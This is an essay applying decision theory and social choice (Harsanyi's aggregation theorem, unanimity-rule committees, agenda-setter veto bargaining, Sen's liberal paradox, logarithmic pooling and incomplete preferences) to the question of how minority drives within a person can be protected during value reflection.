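# Veto rights and disagreement points as protection for minority drives

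## Value reflection as a settlement among drives

People often have lasting motivations, or drives, that conflict. Someone may want both to do ambitious work and to rest and play, and deciding how to spend one Saturday removes neither want. Decision theorists and writers on the mind sometimes treat such a person as a small group of subagents. A subagent is a drive modelled as if it had its own preferences and could accept or refuse proposals. Value reflection is the process by which the whole person examines these conflicting drives and settles what to value. Modelling drives as subagents may fit human psychology well or badly, but it lets theorists use what economists know about how groups combine preferences and bargain.

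Treating value reflection as a settlement among drives also brings in a problem that groups have. A dominant drive has enough weight, or enough control over deliberation, to decide alone if nothing restrains it. A minority drive has less weight than the drives opposed to it. If the dominant drive alone determines the settlement, the minority drive may get nothing, and the loss may be permanent because reflection settles values rather than a single choice.

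### Twelve hours to divide

Suppose a woman has twelve free hours on a Saturday and two drives, one for work and one for play. If she doesn't settle how to divide the day, she dithers, spending three hours on work and three on play and wasting the other six. Compared with that, eight hours of work and four of play is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one drive better off and neither worse off. An even split is also a Pareto improvement, but twelve hours of work is not, because play would fall from three hours to none. Once she uses all twelve hours, no Pareto improvements remain, because any extra hour for one drive is taken from the other. The plans that use all twelve hours form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing among them.

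To choose by calculation, she needs numbers for how much each drive values its hours. The standard way to get them uses gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains the method with fruit, but it works as well with hours. The play drive's worst outcome (no play) is assigned a utility of 0 and its best (twelve hours) a utility of 1. The utility of six hours is then the probability at which the drive is indifferent between six hours for certain and a gamble that yields twelve hours with that probability and none otherwise. If that probability is one half, utility is linear in time. If it is 0.7, the drive dislikes risk, and its utility curve flattens as hours accumulate.

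The construction requires preferences that obey four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can rank any two prospects. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others never changes which of the two is better. Continuity rules out prospects so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of one would settle a comparison. An agent that satisfies all four ranks prospects by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The scale is arbitrary because doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, leaves the preferences unchanged.

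### The weighted sum

The simplest settlement gives each drive a weight and picks the plan with the highest weighted sum of utilities. Let work have weight 2/3 and play 1/3, and let utility equal hours. With *h* hours of work the sum is

(2/3)*h* + (1/3)(12 − *h*) = 4 + *h*/3,

which rises with every hour moved to work. The maximum is twelve hours of work and no play. Nor does this depend on the weights being so unequal, since 51 to 49 gives the same answer.

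Now keep the weights and let each drive's utility be the natural logarithm of its hours. The sum is (2/3) ln *h* + (1/3) ln(12 − *h*), and it peaks where an extra minute adds equally to both terms, that is where 2/(3*h*) = 1/(3(12 − *h*)). The solution is *h* = 8. Play gets four hours, exactly its one-third weight. Other curves give other answers:

| Utility of *h* hours | Work | Play |
|---|---|---|
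| *h* | 12 hours | none |
| *h* to the power 0.9 | almost 12 hours | about 42 seconds |
| square root of *h* | 9.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| ln *h* | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| −1/*h* | about 7 hours | about 5 hours |

The play drive has the same weight in every row, so the time it receives depends on the curvature of its utility, which by the construction above represents its attitude to gambles. A drive with logarithmic utility is indifferent between six hours for certain and an even chance of twelve or three, and it would not risk having no time at all for any finite prize. Continuity rules out such an infinitely bad outcome, so the logarithm applies only to plans that leave each drive some time. The play drive does receive its four hours, but only because it is averse to risk, and a risk-neutral play drive would lose them.

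### Harsanyi's theorem

Refusing to add utilities means rejecting at least one assumption of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Applied to drives, the theorem assumes that every drive satisfies the expected-utility axioms, that the whole person does too, and that the whole person respects ex ante Pareto. "Ex ante" means judged before chance or new information has settled who gains, and "ex post" means judged afterwards. Ex ante Pareto requires that if one prospect is at least as good as another for every drive, it is at least as good for the whole person, and that it is better for the whole person if it is also better for some drive. Under these assumptions, the whole person ranks prospects by some weighted sum of the drives' utilities.

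The core of the proof compares two coin tosses. Suppose the work drive cares only about a promotion and the play drive only about a week by the sea. On the first toss, heads brings both prizes and tails brings neither. On the second, heads brings only the promotion and tails only the week by the sea. Each drive has an even chance of its prize either way, so ex ante Pareto makes the two tosses equally good. If getting neither prize counts as zero, the value of both prizes together must then equal the value of the promotion plus the value of the holiday. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the gamble construction again to show that the value of each single prize is the drive's own utility for it times a constant, the drive's weight.

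This step also removes concern for a minority drive. The second toss always leaves one drive with nothing, while the first treats both drives alike however it lands. Anyone who thinks the second toss is worse for that reason rejects one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe two ways to do this. Some critics accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but not for risky prospects. Others, following Peter Diamond, reject independence for the whole.

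*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) considers a decision maker who only nearly respects the Pareto principle. If everyone favours one option over another, the decision maker may still judge it worse, but not significantly worse. The resulting rule stays close to a weighted sum, so a person who wants to give minority drives more influence than their weights provide has to depart substantially from the assumptions behind that sum.

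Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves his result as an interim step, and needs a further indifference condition to make the weights equal. Since the units of utility are arbitrary, a weight means nothing until someone fixes the scales. Doubling the play drive's utility numbers has the same effect as doubling its weight. The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had only proved "representation theorems", with little ethical import. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) replies that, given an independent ranking of riskless options by total utility, any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank social states by a weighted variant of that total. It is not obvious where the independent ranking would come from for drives.

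Defenders of the weighted sum think it already includes all the equality worth having. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. On this argument, equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and their utility functions already count that aversion. Adding a separate term for equality could lead to a choice that every member thinks is worse than an alternative. This is a serious drawback for drives as much as for people. But the argument offers no protection to a minority drive that is risk-neutral.

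### Two people and a cake

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who works on theories of agency, illustrates this point with Alice and Bob, who each have utility linear in cake and want to merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. Whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. With equal weights, the merged agent is indifferent about the division, so the slightest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery over two outcomes to both of those outcomes, and whoever loses the toss has a strong reason to renege. Ngo argues that the problem is that nothing in the merged agent separately respects Alice's interests and Bob's. They might want it to value fairness between them, but a weighted average of their utilities can't represent that value.

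Commenters replied that the example overlooks what linear utility implies. If Alice's utility really is linear, she will gladly trade her share for an even chance of slightly more than twice as much cake or none. If providing cake will turn out to take fewer resources for one of them, with even odds on which, a merged agent that gives everything to that person produces more cake overall, and both expect to gain. If instead their utilities curve, or each extra cake takes more resources than the last, a weighted sum will usually divide the cake without a lottery. One commenter argued geometrically that a sensible merger should reach the Pareto frontier, and that a weighted sum can do so wherever the frontier curves. On a flat stretch, a coin toss can decide which maximiser to build.

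An earlier exchange in the comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* considers two agents who can either fight or merge. One gets utility 1 if 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, the other if 90 percent becomes staples, and each has a 30 percent chance of winning a fight. A merger that leaves neither worse off than fighting must give each goal at least a 30 percent chance. A maximiser of the weighted sum of their utilities will instead pursue whichever goal scores higher, however small the margin, and the other agent's chance drops to zero. Tossing a coin to choose the goal before building the maximiser gives each agent a 50 percent chance, which both prefer to fighting. The objection was that the finished machine still does not embody what the two wanted jointly, because they reached the compromise themselves before building it.

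I think the commenters are right about expectations and Ngo is right about what follows them. Their main disagreement is whether a bargain made before the outcome is known will hold.

 

Ngo replied that the deal fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Each party has a reason to misstate how much its cake costs, and a reason to defect once it learns that it will get none from now on. This worry applies to drives with some force, because a play drive that loses the toss will still be there the next Saturday, when its fair chance has already passed.

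*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) proves a limit on what averaging can do. It treats each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and defines its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A subagent benefits from joining a group if it expects more utility under the group's pooled distribution than under its own. Linear pooling, a weighted average of the probabilities, can never benefit some members without harming others. The paper compares it to picking a dictator at random, which is what Alice and Bob's coin does. Logarithmic pooling, which raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, can benefit every member if there are at least three possible outcomes.

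The Saturday example shows why a third outcome matters. Suppose the work drive gives probability 0.6 to a mixed day, just under 0.4 to a day of all work and 0.0001 to a day of all play, and the play drive swaps the last two. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling puts about 98 percent on the mixed day, and each drive's expected utility rises from about −0.67 to −0.60. Linear pooling leaves a 20 percent chance of the day each drive rates at 0.0001, and expected utility falls to about −2.33. Without the mixed day, neither method could help both drives. This is a demanding test, since each drive compares the group with having the whole person to itself, whereas the paperclip and staple agents only had to do better than a fight. Lee and colleagues show that even with logarithmic pooling, some sets of subagents cannot all gain under any positive weights, and a subagent can gain while a part of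 it, such as a desire for sleep, loses.

### How one drive overrides another

In the cases so far, every option is available and both drives' utilities enter the sum, but the dominant drive outweighs the minority drive and determines the choice. This is the most visible way for a minority drive to lose, and the easiest to model.

A drive can also control the deliberation. In the logarithmic case, the weights give play four hours only if she thinks of the plan with eight hours of work and four of play. If the work drive controls which plans she considers, and the only candidates are eleven hours of work with one of play and the reverse, the plan with eleven hours of work has the higher weighted sum, even though the play drive's weight and utility function haven't changed. The order in which she considers her reasons, and when she stops, can have a similar effect.

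The most lasting method is to rewrite or suppress the other drive. A woman who arranges her life so that she never meets the friends she used to play with may find after some years that she hardly misses them. If play's weight falls from 1/3 to 1/6, the logarithmic settlement gives it two hours instead of four, and every later calculation will give the same result. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't protect against this, because it assumes a fixed list of individuals with fixed preferences. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concedes that once preferences can change, members have an incentive to create, destroy or modify one another to shift the sum in their favour.

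### Judging a protection

Two standards help in comparing remedies. The first is how much a minority drive keeps relative to a stated fallback. The fallback has to be explicit, since four hours of play is a gain if the fallback is a dithering Saturday with three hours of play, but a loss if it is an even split. It also matters whether the drive actually keeps its share (ex post) or only had a fair chance of it (ex ante). The second standard is decisiveness, meaning how often and how quickly the whole person can choose when her drives conflict.

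The weighted sum is very decisive, since it ranks every pair of options and exact ties are rare. It guarantees nothing on the other standard, because the formula doesn't include the fallback. With logarithmic utilities, play happens to do better than on the dithering Saturday when its weight is 1/3, but worse when its weight is 1/6.

Three protections are meant to change this. A veto lets each drive block a proposed change and keep the status quo, the values or behaviour already in force. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good, so the whole has no single rate for trading the minority drive's interests against the others'. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends Harsanyi's result to such cases by using sets of utility functions. Bargaining with a guaranteed fallback sets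 a disagreement point, the outcome each drive gets if bargaining fails, and aims for a settlement that improves on it. The best-known version maximises the product of the drives' gains over that point.

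## Giving every drive a veto

Under a unanimity rule, nothing changes unless every drive accepts the change, so the worst outcome for any drive is the status quo. In 2019 John Wentworth, who researches theories of agency, described a simple model of this rule.

### A committee that must agree

In Wentworth's example, a person chooses among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. She has two subagents. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. She has one pizza at a time, and when someone offers to swap it for another, she accepts only if the swap lowers neither subagent's utility.

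She will trade a plain cheese pizza for any of the others, and a pizza with either topping for one with both. But she won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. She isn't indifferent between those two, because an indifferent person would swap either one for the other if paid a penny, and she turns the penny down.

The same rule works for the dithering Saturday, which gives each drive three hours. Suppose each drive cares only about its own hours. An offer of nine hours of work and three of play passes, because play loses nothing. So would an even split, or three hours of work and nine of play. Once she has accepted any of these, no Pareto improvements remain, so one drive or the other refuses every further offer. The final plan therefore depends on which offer came first and on where she began. Had she started with eleven hours of work and one of play, she would have stayed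 there.

Although such dependence on history looks inconsistent, a trader cannot exploit it by the usual method of leading someone through a cycle of trades, A for B, B for C and C for A again, and charging a small fee at each step. Every swap she accepts leaves each drive at least as well off as before, so no series of swaps can leave a drive worse off than when it started. If she came back to her original plan minus an hour in fees, some drive would have less than it started with, and that drive would have refused one of the swaps.

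Wentworth also argues the converse, that for any preferences over a finite set of options that contain no cycle, even if they leave some pairs unranked, some committee with a unanimity rule will make exactly the same choices. The smallest such committee has as many members as the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas. This result is about behaviour, so a person whose choices fit a committee need not have anything like one in her head. A reader objected that people who talk about subagents in the mind usually mean more than a few missing preferences.

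Another reader noticed that the result depends mostly on the unanimity rule, and Wentworth agreed. The reader tried other rules on the same subagents. Under one, the mushroom subagent can take over and strip the pizza whenever it doesn't get its way. Pepperoni then turns into plain cheese, plain cheese into mushroom, and mushroom into both when that is offered. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a more realistic version, in which a person who works and neglects her friends burns out and ends up with neither work nor friendship. Her work drive holds a veto, but it can't keep her at work because the other drive can wreck the status quo by itself.

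In another variation, whichever drive gets its way weakens and the other takes over. She then switches from pepperoni to mushroom and back again, and the trader can collect his fees. Both guarantees, the floor and the safety from cycles, hold only if a refusal actually leaves things as they are.

### A floor without a share

If refusing an offer keeps the status quo, no drive ends up below the status quo. This minimum can also rise, because an hour a drive gains today becomes part of the status quo for the next offer. The protection doesn't depend on a drive's weight or its attitude to risk. A drive with one percent of the weight has the same protection as a drive with ninety-nine percent, and the risk-neutral play drive that lost every minute under the weighted sum keeps its three hours.

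Gambles weaken the guarantee. Wentworth's argument covers outcomes that are certain, and he left the extension to uncertain ones as a conjecture. Suppose someone offers to replace the dithering Saturday with a coin toss for all twelve hours. If both drives are risk-neutral, they accept, because each expects six hours instead of three, but the loser gets nothing. The veto protects only what each drive expects before the toss. To protect what a drive ends up with, the rule would have to let it judge a gamble by its worst result, and both drives would then refuse many gambles they expect to gain from.

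The larger limitation is that the dominant drive also has a veto. If play starts with one hour and work with eleven, play stays at one hour, because work will refuse any plan that gives it fewer than eleven. Wentworth compares this to a market, where traders will never spontaneously agree to redistribute their wealth among themselves. If a woman starts to reflect at forty, after work has taken nearly every evening for twenty years, the vetoes would protect work's gains as firmly as the little that play has left. Unless the drives have agreed beforehand to a contract that waives their vetoes, play can gain only from unused time or some other surplus.

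Even when there is a surplus, the veto doesn't determine who gets it. The standard model of this comes from local politics. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, consider an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and proposes a single figure to the voters. If they reject it, a budget fixed by law takes effect. Because the official knows what the voters want, he asks for the largest budget that a majority will prefer to the fallback. The voters can't choose the budget they would like best because nobody offers it.

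Suppose the woman's work drive proposes how many hours she works on Sundays, and her rest drive can veto the proposal and keep the status quo of 0. The rest drive's ideal is 2, since a little tidying-up makes Monday easier, and it dislikes departures in either direction equally. The work drive's ideal is 10. The rest drive will accept anything from 0 to 4, because 4 is as far from 2 as 0 is. The work drive therefore offers 4, and the rest drive accepts (Romer and Rosenthal also count a tie as a yes). This gives the work drive four more hours and leaves the rest drive no better off, although both would have preferred 2 to the status quo.

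| Status quo | Work drive's offer | Rest drive's distance from its ideal, before and after | Hours gained by work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 2 | no change | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The rest drive never gains from the offer in any row. Its outcome depends entirely on the status quo, and the worse the status quo is for rest, the more the work drive can extract. Romer and Rosenthal prove the same for their voters: when the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it further never reduces the budget that passes and can increase it. They also find that a large majority of voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without their approval. Without that tax, a no vote means no spending, and the official can use the threat of no schools to win approval for a very large budget.

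Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its levy often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept the fallback at or above the previous year's nominal spending. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, finds that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. Voters had a veto under both systems, so their gain came from the better fallback.

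The other way to help the rest drive is to let it make the offer. With the same vetoes, preferences and status quo, it would propose 2, the work drive would accept because 2 is better than 0, and rest would have its ideal Sunday. A dominant drive that controls deliberation, and so decides which plans come up, can therefore take the whole surplus without overriding another drive.

This result assumes that the proposer knows exactly how much the veto-holder will tolerate. If he has to guess, the veto-holder does better. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), a proposer who is unsure what the veto-holder will reject can offer a menu of options. It is often best for him to let her choose freely, and she then frequently gets her favourite option. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) allows the proposer to make new offers after a refusal, which gives the veto-holder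 a reason to refuse proposals she prefers to the status quo, in the hope of a better one.

Control over information can also favour the proposer. In Kim, Kim and Van Weelden's *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), the proposer chooses what the veto-holder learns before she decides, and he strictly gains from this when he expects their interests to differ enough. For drives, Romer and Rosenthal's assumption that the proposer knows the veto-holder's preferences is probably more realistic than models that keep those preferences private. After thirty years in the same person, a work drive should have a fair idea of what the rest drive will accept, and it can also influence what the rest drive pays attention to.

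With three or more drives, majority voting would give up the floor that unanimity provides, though it might be quicker. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model a legislature in which one member makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the outcome of the earlier votes. Even though the voters foresee the later proposals and the proposer can't commit to them in advance, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default. The result needs a condition on preferences, which holds when the problem is how to divide something. Under unanimity, by contrast, the proposer of the Sunday hours could get no further than 4.

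### Offers that a drive cannot judge

The rest drive knows what four hours of work on a Sunday are like. But reflection also produces proposals, such as moving abroad or taking up a religious vocation, that a drive may have to accept or refuse with little idea of what they would bring. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study this problem for legislatures and firms in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*. A proposer sees a set of workable options and puts one forward. The responder can veto it, but she can evaluate it only some of the time. Otherwise she knows only that the proposer chose it.

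In the main example, each option has a number *x*, drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The proposer gets *x* and the responder gets 2 − *x*, while the status quo gives both zero. About 86 percent of options benefit both sides. The average option gives the responder 1, so she would accept an option picked at random.

Suppose first that she can never evaluate an offer. The proposer then always chooses the option with the largest *x*, whose expected value among *K* options is

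1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*.

With three options, this is about 1.83, which leaves her an average gain of 0.17, so she accepts. Adding a fourth raises it to about 2.08, so she refuses everything and there is no agreement.

Now suppose there are eight options and she can evaluate the offer a quarter of the time. Accepting every offer she can't evaluate would be a mistake, because the proposer would then make harmful ones too often. Refusing them all would also be a mistake, because he would then have no reason to propose anything harmful, and she would do better to accept. In equilibrium she accepts about 17 percent of the offers she can't evaluate. The proposer offers an option that is good for both about 84 percent of the time, yet only 34 percent of his proposals pass. On average he gets 0.58 and she gets 0.10, whereas an option drawn at random from the set would give him 0.90 and her 1.03.

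A minority drive in this position keeps its floor only on average if it accepts changes without knowing how they will affect it, and if it is cautious, it rejects most of the changes that would have benefited it. Under fairly general conditions, as the number of options grows, the responder's expected gain falls to zero even though nearly every proposal benefits her. The comparison with drives is loose, because drives in one person share their memories. It fits best where the dominant drive directs the search for options and the other drive can't tell in advance what living with the result would be like.

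Ali and colleagues consider several remedies. Raising the chance that the responder can evaluate an offer helps both sides up to a point, and the proposer gains because more of his offers are accepted. A trial month abroad could help a play drive evaluate an offer in this way. Requiring a menu of options has mixed results. If the responder can never evaluate the options, she accepts a menu of two when the set has up to six options, but she accepts a single offer only when the set has up to three. If she can evaluate them a quarter of the time and the set has eight or more options, the proposer can pair one option that she would accept on inspection with one that serves only him. She then refuses both when she can't tell them apart. When the set is large, the menu has to contain at least about 37 percent of it to win her trust.

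### Vetoes over a drive's own concerns

If every drive can block everything, a person with many drives may be deadlocked most of the time. A narrower veto would cover only what the drive cares about. Wentworth pointed out that a market already behaves somewhat like this, because every trader can refuse a trade but cares only about their own basket of goods. He predicted that the subagents in a human usually have veto power over decisions that directly affect what they care about. He thought this fit how people respond to trade-offs involving sacred values, which they refuse to put a price on, such as a friend's trust or a child's safety.

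The market comparison covers two arrangements that are easy to confuse. A trader may object to anything that affects them, but rarely does, because other people's baskets don't affect them. A drive with a strictly narrow veto can't object to anything outside its own area, even when it cares a great deal about what happens there. The two arrangements have the same effect only as long as each drive cares only about its own area.

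Amartya Sen, the economist who criticised Harsanyi's use of his own theorem, proved a theorem about what happens when they don't. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) shows that even a small amount of individual liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle. Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) lists their preferences. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, and would next prefer to read it himself. If each man decides about his own reading, "nobody" ranks above "Prude reads" and "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the three rankings form a cycle.

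A case with two drives shows how this affects narrow vetoes. Suppose the woman has a long novel that she can read at her desk during working hours, read in the evenings, or leave unread. Her work drive has a veto over working hours and her play drive has one over evenings.

- The work drive would like the novel to stay unread. Failing that, it prefers the desk, where the next meeting puts an end to the reading, to the evenings, when she would read until three and ruin the following morning.
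- The play drive likes the desk best, because it enjoys breaking up the working day. Evenings come second, and leaving the novel unread is worst.

She starts with the novel unread. A proposal to read it in the evenings affects only evenings, and play accepts. A proposal to read it at her desk instead affects both areas, and both drives accept because they prefer the desk to the evenings. A proposal to drop the novel then affects only working hours, and work accepts. She is back where she started. If she gives up a minute for each change, she has lost three minutes, and she will accept the first proposal again tomorrow.

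A full veto would have prevented this cycle. With the novel unread, the work drive would have vetoed reading it in the evenings, and it would have stayed unread. If she had started by reading it in the evenings, both drives would have agreed to move the book to her desk, and the play drive would have kept it there. Narrowing the vetoes lets her make more changes, but it removes the protection against cycles and leaves the work drive below its original floor for part of each round.

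Sen's theorem assumes the Pareto principle (P), liberalism (L) and unrestricted domain (U). Unrestricted domain requires the rule to work whatever the individuals' preferences are, and it is the natural condition to relax for drives. As in the market case, if work cared only about working hours and play only about evenings, she would keep the novel to the evenings, because work would veto reading it at her desk. Letting each individual describe the same events in their own way doesn't rule out a conflict between rights and the Pareto principle, according to a result by the philosopher Hun Chung reported in Mapping Ignorance.

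How much this limits narrow vetoes depends on what the drives care about. A refusal to betray a friend is fairly well defined, and other drives can usually plan around it. But drives share hours, money and energy, so whatever one spends is unavailable to the rest. In the example, the work drive has its own reason to object to late reading, because late reading affects work the next morning.

### Whether the drives can all agree on anything

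A veto is worth more to a minority drive if some change exists that everyone would accept. The theorems of Lee and colleagues bear on this, although the status quo doesn't enter into them. Write *P*ᵢ for a subagent's probability distribution over outcomes, whose logarithm is its utility, and *P* for the group's pooled distribution. The subagent's gain in expected utility from joining is then

H(*P*ᵢ) − H(*P*) − KL(*P*‖*P*ᵢ).

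H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the group's distribution is from the subagent's. Because the divergence is never negative, a subagent can gain only if the group's distribution is less spread out than its own, by enough to outweigh the divergence.

With two outcomes this never works for everyone. Let the work drive give probability 0.8 to a day of work and the play drive 0.3, with the rest on a day of play. If the group's probability for work is *x* and a drive's own is *x*ᵢ, the drive's gain simplifies to

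(*x* − *x*ᵢ) ln(*x*ᵢ/(1 − *x*ᵢ)).

Logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives *x* ≈ 0.57. Work loses about 0.32 and play about 0.23, because the compromise leaves each further from what it wanted. If both drives lean towards work, at 0.9 and 0.6, pooling gives *x* ≈ 0.79. The drive at 0.6 gains 0.08 and the drive at 0.9 loses 0.25. Changing the weights changes *x* but keeps it between the two drives' figures, so at least one drive always loses.

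The same formula explains why linear pooling always harms at least one drive. A weighted average of different distributions has higher entropy than its members do on average, so the entropy terms alone make the weighted sum of the gains negative. The divergence terms can only lower it further.

The proof that everyone can gain under logarithmic pooling with three or more outcomes works by constructing an example. Each member puts most of its probability on a shared outcome, a little on a private favourite, and much less on the other members' favourites. With two drives, for instance, each can assign 0.899 to a mixed day, 0.1 to its own kind of day and 0.001 to the other's. The pool then puts about 97.8 percent on the mixed day, and each drive's expected utility rises from about −0.33 to −0.20.

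Two drives can share a first choice and still lose from pooling. If the figures change to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the mixed day is still both drives' favourite and the pool gives it about 63 percent, but pooling lowers each drive's utility from about −0.90 to −0.97. In this example, the two gain from pooling only when each has almost ruled out the other's extreme.

Logarithmic pooling also has a built-in veto. It multiplies probabilities, so if any member with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the group does too, however small that member's weight. Lee and colleagues call this the "veto effect", and linear pooling has no equivalent. But the veto requires a probability of exactly zero. If a drive with one percent of the weight gives an outcome a probability of 0.0001 instead, its factor in the product is 0.0001 to the power 0.01, or about 0.91, so even its extreme dislike barely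 affects the outcome's pooled probability.

For some groups of drives, no weighting benefits every member. Suppose one drive gives 0.98 to a day of work and 0.01 each to a day of play and a mixed day, while another gives 0.98 to play and 0.01 to each of the others. The first gains only if the group puts more than 98 percent on work, and the second only if it puts more than 98 percent on play, so no weights can benefit both. Lee and colleagues prove that such incompatible groups exist for any number of members. The two drives might still agree on an alternative to a wasted Saturday, because a veto requires only an improvement on the status quo. But neither would willingly give up control if it could have the whole person to itself.

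Their theorem about the parts of a member raises a problem for any system of vetoes. The play drive in the successful case could consist of two parts with equal weight. One is a love of long empty days, which gives 91 percent to the day of play and 8 percent to the mixed day. The other is a love of company, which gives 99.9 percent to the mixed day. Pooling the two logarithmically gives exactly the original play drive, and the result for the whole person doesn't change.

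| | Expected utility alone | Expected utility in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Play drive as a whole | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| Love of long empty days | −0.33 | −2.50 |
| Love of company | −0.01 | −0.20 |

The play drive gains, but both of its parts lose. The love of empty days loses because the mixed day, which it hardly wants, is now almost certain. The love of company was already close to its highest possible utility, so even a small chance of the other days lowers its utility.

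The play drive will approve the merger if it holds a single veto and compares the group with acting alone, but if each of its parts holds a veto, both will refuse. So someone has to decide which drives count before handing out vetoes, and the mathematics doesn't settle this. Lee and colleagues show that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into as many different subagents as one likes. A dominant drive that controlled the list of members could deny the love of empty days a veto by leaving it off.

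## Incomplete preferences and the incentive to complete them

The woman who won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni, has incomplete preferences. A committee with vetoes produces such preferences, but a person can also have them without any committee, if she simply can't rank a life devoted to work against one with plenty of room for play. Without a single exchange rate between work and play, she can't calculate that a bit more work outweighs all her play. This seems to benefit her play drive, but whether it does depends on what she does when two options are unranked.

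### Unranked is different from equal

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. She is indifferent if she considers each at least as good as the other. If she considers neither at least as good as the other, her preferences have a gap. You can't tell from a single choice whether she is indifferent or has a gap, because she has to pick something in both cases.

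A small improvement distinguishes indifference from a gap in preferences, as the refused penny did with the pizzas. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) compares two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar, and in that case her preferences have a gap.

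The general test is to find an option A, a slightly better option A+, and an option B that is unranked against both. No single utility function fits this pattern, because if "unranked" meant "equal", A and A+ would have the same utility as B, so A+ would be no better than A.

Several utility functions together do fit it. Let *U* be a set of them. Then

X is at least as good as Y exactly when E[*u*(X)] ≥ E[*u*(Y)] for every *u* in *U*,

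where E is the expected value. When the functions disagree, the pair is unranked. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, was the first to develop expected utility theory on this basis. One of his theorems turned out to be false as stated, and a correction by Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as they would for a person with a finite list of drives. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that for a broad class of prizes, any preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms have such a set of functions, which is essentially unique.

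The width of the set determines how much a minority drive gains from this. Suppose the woman values a Saturday at *w* times its hours of work plus (1 − *w*) times its hours of play, and accepts a range of values for *w*. She then prefers a change only if it raises the Saturday's value at both ends of the range.

| Range of work's weight *w* | Extra work that outweighs one lost hour of play |
|---|---|
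| exactly 2/3 | more than half an hour |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | more than 2 hours |
| 1/10 to 9/10 | more than 9 hours |
| 0 to 1 | no amount |

Compared with the dithering Saturday, spending twelve hours on work gives work nine more hours and play three fewer, a gain of three hours for each hour lost. She prefers it in the first two rows, although it leaves play with nothing. She doesn't in the third row, but a larger gain for work could still outweigh play's loss there. Only the full range, which includes each drive's own utility function, gives the same ranking as a committee with vetoes.

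### Choosing between unranked options

Even the full range determines only her preferences. Suppose she has three options: the dithering Saturday, eight hours of work and four of play, or twelve hours of work. She prefers the second to the first because both drives gain, but she doesn't rank the third against either of the other two. If she may take any option that isn't worse than another available one, she may take the twelve hours of work. Play then gets nothing, and she hasn't acted against any of her preferences. So a dominant drive that controls deliberation can choose its favourite among the unranked options.

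To protect play, she also needs a rule for unranked pairs. Bewley (2002) proposes one in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986. He represents uncertainty with a set of probabilities, and a person prefers one gamble to another if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set. Suppose a new job will succeed with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and is worth 10 if it succeeds and −6 if it fails. Its expected value lies between −1.2 and 3.6, so it is unranked against staying put. Bewley adds an "inertia assumption" that a person keeps the status quo unless she prefers the alternative. Without it, he notes, any choice between incomparable options would be arbitrary. If the set contains the drives' utility functions instead of probabilities, inertia gives each drive a veto.

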